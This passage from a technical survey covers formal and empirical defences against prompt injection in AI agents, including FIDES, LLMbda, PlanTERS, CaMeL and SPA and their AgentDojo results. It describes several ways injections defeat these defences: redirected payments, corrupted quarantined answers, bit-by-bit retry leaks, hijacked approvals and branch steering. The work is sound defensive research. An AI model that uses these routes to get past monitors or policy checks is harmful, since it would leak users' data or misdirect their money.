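for every t, a, n and n′. A reviewer that never receives explanations, such as Claude Code's, meets this condition automatically. One that reads them and sometimes finds them convincing does not. Hu's controlled comparison of notes tests for roughly this kind of failure.

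The equation is arguably too strict, since it also stops a reviewer from treating a suspicious note as a reason to refuse a payment. A weaker condition would let an explanation lower the chance of approval, compared with no explanation, but never raise it. An outsider could then block payments, which is a nuisance, but couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve one. Even this condition would make the reviewer refuse some honest payments that a good explanation would have cleared up. Neither version limits the email's influence on the action itself.

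Under transparent endorsement, the reviewer also can't take a passcode in the plan as proof that the user wants the payment, even if only the user should know the passcode. The assistant may have copied it from another message, much as faulty code copied the password into the guess.

Under Louck's rule for agent memory, a value from an untrusted source can be used for a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as an internal registry and the bank, or if the user authorises that exact payment. The rule doesn't rely on persuasion. Two copies of a web page don't count as confirmation, and the agent's own paraphrase of the page stays untrusted. The guarantee depends on the system having labelled each source correctly and on suitable sources existing. A small plumbing firm, for example, may not appear in any registry, in which case the user has to confirm the payment.

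### Influence in bits

The conditions so far treat influence as all or nothing. Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009), in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, measured the amount of influence in order to reduce false alarms from taint tracking in ordinary programs. Software that watches for hijacking may raise an alarm whenever outside input affects which instruction runs next, but input often does this legitimately, for example when someone picks an item from a menu. A menu choice can lead only to the few places the programmer listed, whereas an attacker who has overwritten a return address may be able to send the program almost anywhere in memory.

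Their measure is channel capacity, the greatest amount of information that the input can convey through the output. For a program without randomness, if the input can produce N different outputs, the capacity is

log₂ N bits

This figure describes the worst case, which suits security because the attacker chooses the input. The results below apply it to what an outsider might control in a plan.

| What the outsider can choose | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
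|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| An eight-digit account number | 100 million | about 26.6 |
| 200 letters of text | 26²⁰⁰ | about 940 |

The last figure is 200 × log₂ 26, or about 200 × 4.70, for a 26-letter alphabet without spaces. A short explanation can therefore carry about 35 times as much of the outsider's influence as the account number. This helps explain why some designs let a model that has read untrusted text return only a yes or no, a number or an item from a list, which leaves little room for an argument or a new instruction.

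### When one bit is enough

The objection is that capacity measures how many options the outsider has, but not how harmful they are. The outsider needs only one bit if a yes or no decides whether the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice, while 940 bits of text in a payment reference that nobody reads may do no harm. If the reviewer ignores payment references, the 26.6 bits in the account number matter more than those 940.

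Randomness makes the mismatch worse. In the earlier example, a carefully worded email triples the chance that a payment goes to the plumber's old account, from 1% to 3%, even though the capacity of that channel is only about 0.004 bits per email.

A limit on bits also has to cover everything an outsider can influence over time, not just one field in one plan, because small amounts add up when an attacker can retry. Garby and colleagues describe an ordinary retry loop outside CaMeL's tracked code that let an attacker extract a whole secret one bit at a time. They also object to FIDES's untracked control flow, and they extend that objection to an optional exception that lets values with few possibilities pass a policy check because their influence is bounded. FIDES's own evaluation left the exception switched off.

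Restricting the outsider to a short list does help if someone trustworthy has checked every item on it. Choosing the wrong saved account is an inconvenience if both still belong to the plumber, but if the old one now belongs to someone else, a one-bit choice is enough to lose the money. The same condition applies to what the reviewer reads. Replacing the assistant's 200-letter note with a box marked "account details checked: yes" cuts the capacity from 940 bits to one but keeps the claim most likely to get the payment approved.

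## Machine-checked proofs about AI agents

The classical theorems cover programs whose steps someone wrote in advance, but a model chooses many of an agent's steps. Three recent formal results, on systems called FIDES, LLMbda and PlanTERS, address this by proving properties of the software around the model. None of them assumes that the model resists injections. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, verified the theorems about LLMbda and PlanTERS. The FIDES proof is on paper, and both later projects compare their work with it.

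### How FIDES labels a context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that splits an agent into a fixed loop and a planner. In each round, the loop passes the latest message to the planner, which selects the next action: query the model, call a tool or finish. Before any tool call, the loop checks a policy written in terms of labels. Each label has an integrity part, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality part, which can be a list of the people who may read the data.

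The simplest planner keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it whenever a message arrives:

label(history) = label(earlier history) ⊕ label(new message)

The model's reply gets the label of the history. A tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. This applies Denning's combining rule to a model without working out which messages affected the reply, and it over-taints as MITRE's low-water mark policy does.

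FIDES avoids some of this by hiding text from the model. If a tool's result has a stricter label than the conversation, the planner stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In the invoice example, the model could still propose a payment to "the account number in that email" without seeing the number. The call keeps the label T because the model chose it without reading the email, and the account number keeps the label U when the software fills it in.

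These separate labels would help a reviewer because they show that an outsider could have chosen the account but could not have made the decision to pay. Someone still has to choose a policy for what to allow. Requiring both the call and its arguments to be trusted would block the plumber's payment, while checking only the call would allow a payment to an attacker's account. Costa and colleagues also suggest setting different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a message's recipient to be trusted but allowing untrusted text in its body.

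### What FIDES guarantees

The introduction to Garby and colleagues' paper credits FIDES with a noninterference theorem. Costa and colleagues in fact chose a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps the agent performs, and let g be the combined effect of those steps on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂,

if d₁ and d₂ agree on public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on public data

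Because g is the same on both sides, the definition rules out copying a secret into public data but allows the choice of steps to reveal information about it. An agent that sent "yes" if the user's balance was above 10,000 pounds and "no" otherwise would satisfy the definition, since neither message contains the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would more or less forbid using any tool that writes public data after any tool that may read secrets. They also assume that the model always gives the same reply to the same input, whereas deployed models usually sample their replies.

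Explicit secrecy is about whether secrets leak, so it doesn't show that the email has no influence on the plan. The policy check protects against bad payments, but it depends on the labels being right. One test task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description, but the agent saw that the amount was large, judged it suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because amounts had the label T. Anyone who can send the user money can choose an amount, so a real bank should probably label amounts U.

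### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for writing agents, so the theorems about it cover every agent someone could write in it, including agents whose model writes new code while the agent runs. Programs can send the model a message, receive a reply, fork the conversation (work in a temporary copy) and clear it. A reply can contain code, which runs immediately.

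The interpreter keeps one label for the conversation and another, called pc, for the program's current position. While code from a reply is running, pc is at least as strict as the conversation's label, so an untrusted email also taints whatever that code computes. To handle Fenton's skipped-branch problem, the interpreter stops the run if the program tries to add a message to a trusted conversation inside a branch that untrusted data selected.

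Clearing a conversation deletes its messages and resets its label to pc, but it doesn't affect values the program has already taken out. Suppose the program forks the conversation, clears the copy, asks the model there to find the account number in the email, and then returns to the original. The original never contained the email, so its label is still T. The account number is labeled U, and if the program pastes it into the original conversation, that conversation becomes U too. Clearing lets an agent continue other work after reading untrusted content, but it doesn't make what the agent learned trustworthy. If the untrusted content caused the clearing, pc is U, so the empty conversation is also U.

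### Noninterference for a model that samples

Some runs of an agent never finish, for example because a policy check stops them, so the probabilities of the finished outcomes can add up to less than 1. Let μ and ν be two such sets of probabilities. Garby and colleagues call them compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if some third set ω, also with a total of at most 1, satisfies for every outcome q

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

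Their main theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. It applies to programs that never use endorsement. For every label m, every pair of conversations C₀ and C₁, and every pair of programs e₀ and e₁ (with any data they contain),

C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ implies ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

The symbol ∼ₘ means the two sides look the same to an observer who sees only data whose label may flow to m. The double brackets stand for the probabilities of the outcomes as that observer sees them. If m covers everything trusted, the theorem means that changing the email can't change any trusted result, except by changing whether the run finishes. If every run finishes, compatible probabilities must be equal, and the theorem becomes the probabilistic condition that a plan unaffected by the email must meet.

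If every run finishes, the assistant that picks the plumber's old account 1% of the time after an ordinary email and 3% after a carefully worded one picks the new account 99% and 97% of the time. Any ω would have to assign at least 3% to the old account and 99% to the new one, a total of 102%, so the theorem rules out this difference for a choice with the label T. If 9% of runs stopped after the first email and 5% after the second, the assistant might pick the new account 90% and 92% of the time. An ω of 3% for the old account and 92% for the new one would then be enough, and the theorem would allow the difference. Garby and colleagues prove that a difference allowed in this way is never larger than the average share of unfinished runs, which is 7% here.

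The proof of TIPNI uses a hypothetical second interpreter that replaces any computation with an empty value as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer. This interpreter gives every visible outcome at least as high a probability as the real one does. Its probabilities are the same for both inputs, so they serve as the ω that the definition requires.

Because of the exception for unfinished runs, a retry loop outside the language could still leak a secret bit by bit, as CaMeL's could. Garby and colleagues' agent retries inside the language. It tests its code on made-up tool results until the code works, and only then runs it on real data.

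The interpreter in the proof is the same program that calls the model, which is a strength of the result. The proof assumes that the model's replies depend only on the current conversation, so it doesn't cover a service that remembers earlier conversations. The programmer also has to label every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

### Endorsement confined to one dimension

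An LLMbda program can mark an untrusted value as trusted with an endorse statement, which names a new integrity level. The result gets the label

pc ⊕ (the new integrity level, the value's existing confidentiality)

If the account number comes from a confidential email, it starts out labeled untrusted and secret. Endorsing it can make it trusted, but it stays secret. The payment tool will then accept it, while a tool that posts to a public website will still refuse it.

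The formula includes pc so that a hijacked model can't get its own output accepted by writing an endorse statement into its reply. When code runs because of untrusted content, pc is U, and any value endorsed in that code stays untrusted. The endorse statement has to be in code that a person or model wrote before the email came in.

Garby and colleagues' second theorem, insulated TIPNI, is the same statement for observers who ignore integrity and distinguish only public from secret. It holds regardless of what the attacker writes or how often the program endorses something. Secrets still can't affect public results, except for whether the run finishes.

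The theorem does not prevent the agent from paying the wrong person. In the few attacks that succeeded in testing, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking every endorsement of file contents stopped these attacks but also made legitimate versions of the task impossible.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

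Some agents are meant to give out private data. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests using the user's calendar violates noninterference even when it works as intended. Dongol's PlanTERS therefore examines whether an injection lets the attacker learn anything the task would not have revealed anyway.

PlanTERS covers plan-then-execute agents in which trusted software carries out the plan and every call goes through a runtime monitor. The attacker chooses the emails, which text the model treats as an instruction, and at which steps the model follows it. Each time it does, the model makes one call that isn't in the plan, and that call can include anything in the agent's memory. The plan then continues.

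The comparison is with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Write real(s, w) for what the attacker sees when the user's data is s and the attacker's email is w, and ref(s, w) for what the attacker would see from the reference agent. Leaving aside some bookkeeping about the agent's starting memory, the agent is relatively secure if, for all s and s′,

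real(s, w) ≠ real(s′, w) for some w implies ref(s, w′) ≠ ref(s′, w′) for some w′

An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar doesn't count as a failure, because a genuine meeting request would have got the calendar too. The assistant does fail if an injection makes it add a password reset code, because the reference agent wouldn't send that code in reply to any email.

The definition is quite permissive because w′ can depend on the secrets. Suppose the task lets an outsider guess a secret number once and learn only whether the guess is right, and an injection makes the agent send the number itself. For any two numbers, some guess would distinguish them, so the agent meets the definition even though the injection revealed much more. Dongol also defines a stricter version that closes this gap by requiring the reference agent's input to be chosen without knowing the secret.

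### Why the fence comes before the first read

A fence is a rule in the monitor that takes tools away from the agent. Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. This holds for every plan and for whatever the attacker makes the model obey, provided that the times at which it obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance. The model can't obey an email before reading it, and after that the monitor silently denies the injected calls, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have shown. The theorem also holds under the stricter definition.

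The idea comes from work on processors that can leak data when they run instructions ahead of time. On those processors, a barrier just before the leaking instruction may be enough. In an agent, an injection adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any point after reading the email, so a later barrier may come too late. Dongol illustrates this with plans that lock the sending tool at different points.

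| Order of steps | What an injected message could reveal |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

The drawback is that the agent can't use the withdrawn tools afterwards. If the payment tool is withdrawn, the assistant can read the plumber's invoice but can't pay it. Checking relative security doesn't reveal this problem, because the reference agent can't pay either. Even a monitor that denied everything would satisfy relative security, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

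An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. Dongol shows that returning them is safe if the model starts a fresh session and keeps nothing from earlier ones. But in a real attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, instructions saved in one conversation were still there in later ones. To prevent this, PlanTERS treats loading the memory as another untrusted read, which takes the tools away again. The same applies to an invoice that the assistant stores one day and pays the next.

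The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call. In a more general version, an injection can run a small program that changes the agent's variables. The injection could then put a secret into a message that the plan already sends, and the fence would not stop it. The guarantee holds again if the injected program's changes are discarded and the fence covers reads as well as calls.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

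An approval lets an agent use a tool after reading untrusted content. Dongol proves that a design leaks if an approval permits the next message whatever it contains. Suppose the user reads a draft reply and approves it. An injection can then make the model send private data before the reply. The monitor allows that message, which uses up the approval, and then blocks the reply the user approved.

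If the approval instead covers the exact arguments, the monitor allows an injected message only if it is identical to the approved reply. An attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages then learns nothing extra. This holds for every injection that tries to send something, as long as the model eventually stops following the injection and the planned steps eventually run.

An attacker who can also see timing may learn slightly more. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected copy goes through one step earlier than planned, so the attacker can tell that the two match. This leak is negligible if the secret is a long code, but it could reveal the whole secret if the secret is a yes or no and the approved reply is "yes".

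Even if timing is ignored, this kind of attacker sees less than a real one. PlanTERS compares two runs only if the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads, so it can miss a secret that changes the number of messages by one.

The result supports authorisations tied to one exact payment, like the single-use kind Louck proposes. But the approval is a trusted input in the proof, so the proof doesn't show whether the approval was right. If the approved payment names an attacker's account, the monitor will allow it.

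### When an injection can only corrupt an answer

In the dual-model design, an injection can only make the quarantined model's answers wrong. Dongol lets the attacker choose those answers freely, based on anything the quarantined model receives.

In one example, the plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an email, has it write a reply, and sends the reply to the email's author. Normally the reply would use only the email, but an injection in the email can make the model quote the notes. The plan then sends the notes to the attacker, even though its steps haven't changed.

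Labels on the values prevent this. The reply has a private label because the model had access to the notes, so the monitor refuses to send it. This makes the agent secure whatever the quarantined model writes, but it also blocks honest replies. The notes can still leak if error messages show the attacker what the monitor refused.

Labels that follow only values still miss implicit flows. Dongol gives a plan that sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so the monitor allows them, but an injected answer can make the number depend on the notes. CaMeL's strict mode also labels data according to the conditions that led to it. This should close the gap, but PlanTERS doesn't model that mode.

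An injection could also corrupt the answer that gives the plumber's account number. PlanTERS does not cover the resulting payment unless it leaks information. FIDES and LLMbda can block the payment by checking integrity labels, but the same check blocks payment of legitimate invoices.

### Where a reviewer would fit

In FIDES, a reviewer would be another model call, and its answer would take the label of what it read. If the plan is labeled U, the reviewer's approval is also labeled U. FIDES's optional exception for values with few possibilities could let a yes or no through, but that one bit is enough to approve a fraudulent payment.

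In LLMbda, a program could fork the conversation, clear the copy and ask the model there to review the plan. This gives the reviewer a clean context, but a plan written after the model read the email keeps the label U, so the review conversation and the verdict get that label too. Before relying on the verdict, the programmer has to endorse it and any untrusted arguments in the payment. The secrecy theorem still holds after these endorsements, but there is no longer a guarantee that the email can't affect the payment.

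PlanTERS accepts approvals as trusted inputs, assuming that the attacker can't write to their source. Dongol gives a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders as an example of a source that fails this assumption. A reviewer meets it if it approves the plan before the agent reads anything, but probably not if it reads a proposal shaped by the email, since the email may have affected the reviewer's answer.

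A proof could treat the reviewer as another model under the attacker's influence, but if it allows for any behaviour, it has to allow for a reviewer that approves everything. Dongol reaches a similar result for spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text as text the model should not obey. The agent leaks however the text is marked, because the attacker can choose a model that ignores the marks. It becomes secure only if the model is assumed to follow them. A useful theorem about a reviewer would likewise have to assume which harmful plans it refuses, and that assumption would need experimental evidence.

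## Benchmark tests of dual-model and plan-first agents

Proofs do not show how much useful work an agent can still do under the rules they assume. Most published measurements of this, and of how often attacks succeed in practice, come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines legitimate tasks with attacks.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated settings, each with tools that read and change stored data such as an inbox or a list of transactions. A user task is an honest request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants instructions to carry out the injection task in a place where an outsider could plausibly write and the agent will look during the user's task. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same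 setting.

| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version has more attacks in the workspace setting, for a total of 949 pairs.

Ordinary code scores each run by checking the stored data at the end, for example to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark also gives the agent each attacker's goal as a user request, which shows whether the agent can achieve it.

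The main scores are the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during one, and the attack success rate. The last counts only attacks that achieve their whole goal, so an injection can change what an agent does without counting as a success. One travel attack is meant to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. It scored 0% against GPT-4o, although the model often did one of the two. For most of the models tested in 2024, the share of user tasks completed was also 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack.

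One of the simplest defences in the original tests was a tool filter, in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any outside data. This cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. A request to summarise emails needs only the tool that reads email, so the agent can't follow an injected instruction to send one. The filter doesn't help when the user's task needs every tool the attacker wants, which was true of 17% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks. It also fails when the agent can't tell which tools it needs until it has read some of the data.

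### A correct plan with the wrong address

The dual-model design goes further than a tool filter by keeping untrusted text away from the planner throughout the task. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the version he proposed in 2023. The planner is a privileged model that receives the user's request and can call tools. When it needs information from an email, it asks a quarantined model, which can read the email but has no tools. The answer goes into a named slot such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model sees only the name, not the answer, and can use the name to have the software display the contents.

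The Google DeepMind researchers who designed CaMeL found a gap in this approach. In their example, the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the two details, fetch the document and send it. But an instruction hidden in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The agent then carries out every step the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker. The plumber's invoice example has the same weakness.

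CaMeL addresses this by having the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and records which sources each value came from. The quarantined model still extracts information, and its answers become variables in the program. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function. In Willison's example, the policy allows an email only if the recipient's address is trusted; otherwise, the system can ask the user.

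Garby and colleagues point out that when a program fails in CaMeL, a retry loop sends the planner an error message that can depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages to limit the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee.

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, although AgentDojo counted two successes that CaMeL's designers consider outside it. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had written. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including the text that AgentDojo's code was searching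 for.

### A plan that nobody revises

SPA, the plan-first system from Girrens and Wang, closes the retry channel altogether. Its planner receives the user's request, the list of tools and short descriptions of any results stored from earlier requests. It writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including branches and loops. Software then carries trust and secrecy labels through the whole plan and rejects it if, for example, an untrusted value would reach a tool that requires trusted input. No step runs until the plan passes this check. When a step needs untrusted text, a quarantined model reads it and must answer in a fixed format.

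Nothing from the run goes back to the planner, not even error messages or the reasons for a refusal. If the plan is badly formed, breaks a rule or hits an error, the request fails. Girrens and Wang chose this design because a planner that could keep revising a refused plan might eventually produce an unsafe version that the checker accepts.

They tested SPA with gpt-5.4-nano in both roles, on 97 runs without attacks and 949 with them.

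| SPA's label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| On | 29.0% | 0.0% |

The 0.4% represents four successful attacks, all on the same banking task. Turning on the checks stopped those four but reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. About 53% of runs ended with the checker rejecting the plan, typically because a value from an untrusted tool would have filled an argument that had to be trusted.

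This makes the checks seem to add far too little protection for what they sacrifice, partly because of the attacks AgentDojo includes. In 83% of the original pairs, the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task doesn't, so a planner that has already finished planning will usually defeat it. SPA's checks protect against attacks that need no extra tool, such as replacing the account number on an invoice, and AgentDojo has relatively few of those.

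Girrens and Wang also tried hiding the descriptions of the installed tools from the planner, since a malicious tool could use its description to influence the plan. The planner had to make up the tools it needed, and software then tried to match them to real ones. About three quarters of runs failed at the matching stage, and the agent completed only 14.1% of tasks even with the label checks off. No attacks succeeded, but this is weak evidence that hiding the descriptions protects the agent, because so few plans ran.

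Girrens and Wang also split the tasks into conversations of two to five requests to test whether an injection stored during one request affects the plan for a later one. With the label checks off and stored results hidden from the planner, 0.3% of attacks succeeded. When the planner could read them, 0.6% succeeded, and the agent completed 65.9% of tasks instead of 62.5%. The small difference in attack success is only mildly reassuring, because the attack text wasn't written to take effect in a later request, and Girrens and Wang call the test a weak probe of that danger.

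### What the fixed plan stops and what the checks stop

The banking test by Garby and colleagues helps separate these two kinds of protection. Their LLMbda agent writes its program before it sees any real data. They ran all 144 banking pairs three times with each of three models, and the agent resisted all but two of the 1,296 attacks. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks off and on. For the two models they used with both systems, the table shows how many of the 48 runs without an attack (16 tasks, three runs each) completed the task.

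| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, checks on | 36 (75.0%) | 31 (64.6%) |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 (66.7%) | 34 (70.8%) |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 (37.5%) | 18 (37.5%) |

The LLMbda agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and turning the checks on roughly halved CaMeL's total. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are around ±20 percentage points, so the LLMbda agent and CaMeL without checks could still differ by a fair amount. The drop in CaMeL's score seems more reliable because it occurred with both models. It is also compatible with CaMeL's 77% on the whole benchmark, since banking accounts for only 16 of the 97 tasks and many banking tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file.

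The LLMbda agent completed more tasks than CaMeL partly because its planner may endorse data in advance, for example by deciding that a payment may use the contents of a file the user named. Without this option, it completed 26 tasks with MiMo-v2.5 instead of 31. That is still well above CaMeL's 18, so endorsement explains only part of the difference. The LLMbda agent also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison is less even than it looks. Both successful attacks depended on endorsement.

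Garby and colleagues then sorted the 144 pairs by whether a sensible plan for the user's task could ever carry out the attack. In 97 of them, it couldn't. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. In the other 47, the plan already includes the kind of action the attacker wants. About two thirds of the attacks fail because the agent plans before it reads the injected text, whether or not any checks are on.

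Even in the 47 harder pairs, CaMeL without its checks resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs with MiMo-v2.5 and in all 141 with GPT-5.2. The design did not guarantee this result, so either the models mostly ignored the planted text or the attacks were poorly suited to changing a value inside a correct plan. Garby and colleagues calculate that a perfect score on 47 pairs is still compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

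CaMeL without its checks also failed twice among the 97 supposedly easy pairs. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a loop that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained, with a case for each tool. The planner had finished the program before reading the file, but the program still let whoever had written the file choose the agent's actions.

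### When the planner has to read

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls works for all the data the agent might find. Their example is to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. They classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, most of them in banking and Slack. Xiang and colleagues count only six tasks that require a change of plan or permissions, probably because a plan with a branch written in advance can handle many of the others.

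FIDES keeps untrusted results in hidden variables. Its planner can have a quarantined model extract information from one variable into another hidden variable. If the planner's next step depends on a variable's contents, it can open the variable, which adds the contents to its context. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything and with one that can never open a variable or use a quarantined model. All three used GPT-4o. The figures are averages over five runs, and the completion rates, measured without attacks, are also averaged across the four settings.

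| Planner | Successful attacks, checks off | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 152 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Never opens a variable | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES, opens some variables | 21 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The first column is some of the clearest evidence that injected instructions reach plans because the planner reads them. Under the same attacks, the same model failed 152 times when it read everything, 21 times when it could choose whether to read the untrusted text, and never when it didn't see that text. The other columns show the drawback of withholding the text, since the planner that never saw it completed little more than half as many tasks as the one that read everything. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks on grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

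With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any of the three planners, but the test made attacks easier to block than they would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. Without seeing the attacks first, a real bank has to decide which fields an outsider can write to.

The counts also leave out some cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks. For the planner that never opened a variable, there were 12, all in travel tasks. Across the planners, the excluded cases included actions that the checks had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions. The last group matters to a user who asks for a hotel recommendation and gets the attacker's hotel, even if the plan was correct.

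### Passing back numbers instead of text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, propose a compromise for agents that need some information about what they are acting on. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and may pass back only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote. None of these can contain an instruction in ordinary language. The researchers built three agents this way.

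The shopping agent must consider product reviews, which anyone can write. Its quarantined part reads each review and returns two numerical scores, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged part sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the tests, a malicious reviewer tried to scare the agent away from a competitor's product.

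The calendar agent negotiates a meeting by email. Its quarantined part reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested time slots, and its privileged part compares those slots with the user's calendar. The attacker tried to make the agent reveal the calendar's contents.

The third agent fixes software bugs described in public bug reports. The quarantined part reads the report and the code, then returns a file number and the numbers of the lines that look wrong. The privileged part edits the code without seeing the report. The attacker tried to make the agent create an unrelated file.

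| Agent and model | Test cases | Tasks completed, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 500 requests, 5 trials each | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 100 pairs of people | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing, Claude Sonnet 4 | 247 bug reports | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

The restriction cost almost nothing when a few numbers or time slots contained most of what the planner needed. It was much more expensive for the bug-fixing agent, which knew where a problem was but not what it was. (The defended version of that agent was also working on reports with injections in them, while the undefended one had clean reports, so part of the drop may have another cause.)

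A zero attack success rate here means that no planted command got through. The untrusted text still affects what the planner does, because the planner acts on numbers drawn from that text. If the quarantined agent returns the wrong line numbers, the privileged agent will start by editing around those lines. The shopping agent's medians are reliable only if most of the reviews are honest, which Jacob and colleagues state as an assumption. They also note that a trading agent that follows social media could be immune to injected commands and still lose money if someone posted many false complaints about a company.

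The protection also depends on how narrow the types are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could learn about outside software through a strict format that limits names to 30 characters. Willison isn't sure this is short enough. Thirty letters can carry about 141 bits, compared with 26.6 for an eight-digit account number, and unlike digits, they can spell out words.

### Branches written in advance

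Agents that operate a computer through its screen especially need to look at it as they work, because they can't know in advance where a button will be or whether a warning will pop up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual-model design to these agents. The planner writes a branching plan before it sees the screen, and a separate model looks at the screen and tests the plan's conditions, such as whether a certain window is open. That model's answers determine which branch the agent follows but never reach the planner, so nothing on the screen can add a step to the plan.

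With this approach, larger closed models kept up to 57% of their performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. That seems high for agents that have to foresee every screen, but it still means these models lost at least 43% of their performance. Some small open models improved, by up to 19%.

The remaining weakness is what the paper calls branch steering. An attacker who controls part of the screen can, for example, use a fake button to lead the agent into a dangerous branch already in the plan. This is an implicit flow, like the wording that leads the assistant to choose the plumber's old account. To defend against this, the paper adds redundant checks of what is on the screen. A reviewer that approved the plan at the start would have approved every branch, including ones that are sensible only in circumstances the attacker has faked.

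An agent that re-plans after seeing the unexpected screen can respond sensibly, but its new plan then depends on whatever the screen contained. The designs above handle this in different ways: SPA abandons the task, CaMeL returns a censored error message, the LLMbda agent revises its plan beforehand using invented data, and FIDES lets the planner read the content but restricts what it may do afterwards. None of them lets a planner read arbitrary untrusted text and then act on it freely without becoming vulnerable again.

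AgentDojo isn't a demanding test of this because so few of its tasks need it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks that need planning along the way and in which some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent that ignored everything it read in a web page would do well on most of AgentDojo, but it couldn't install a program by following the instructions on the developer's site. Narisetty and colleagues report that AgentDyn's designers retested CaMeL and found that it, like other defences of this type, blocked legitimate work in realistic tasks.

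### Attacks that came before the defence

All of these results depend on how strong the attacks are. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have tested defences like CaMeL and FIDES only on static attacks, which are chosen without regard to the defence. They cite an earlier study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences that work by training models or filtering text. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but attacks designed specifically against them succeeded more than 90% of the time in most cases.

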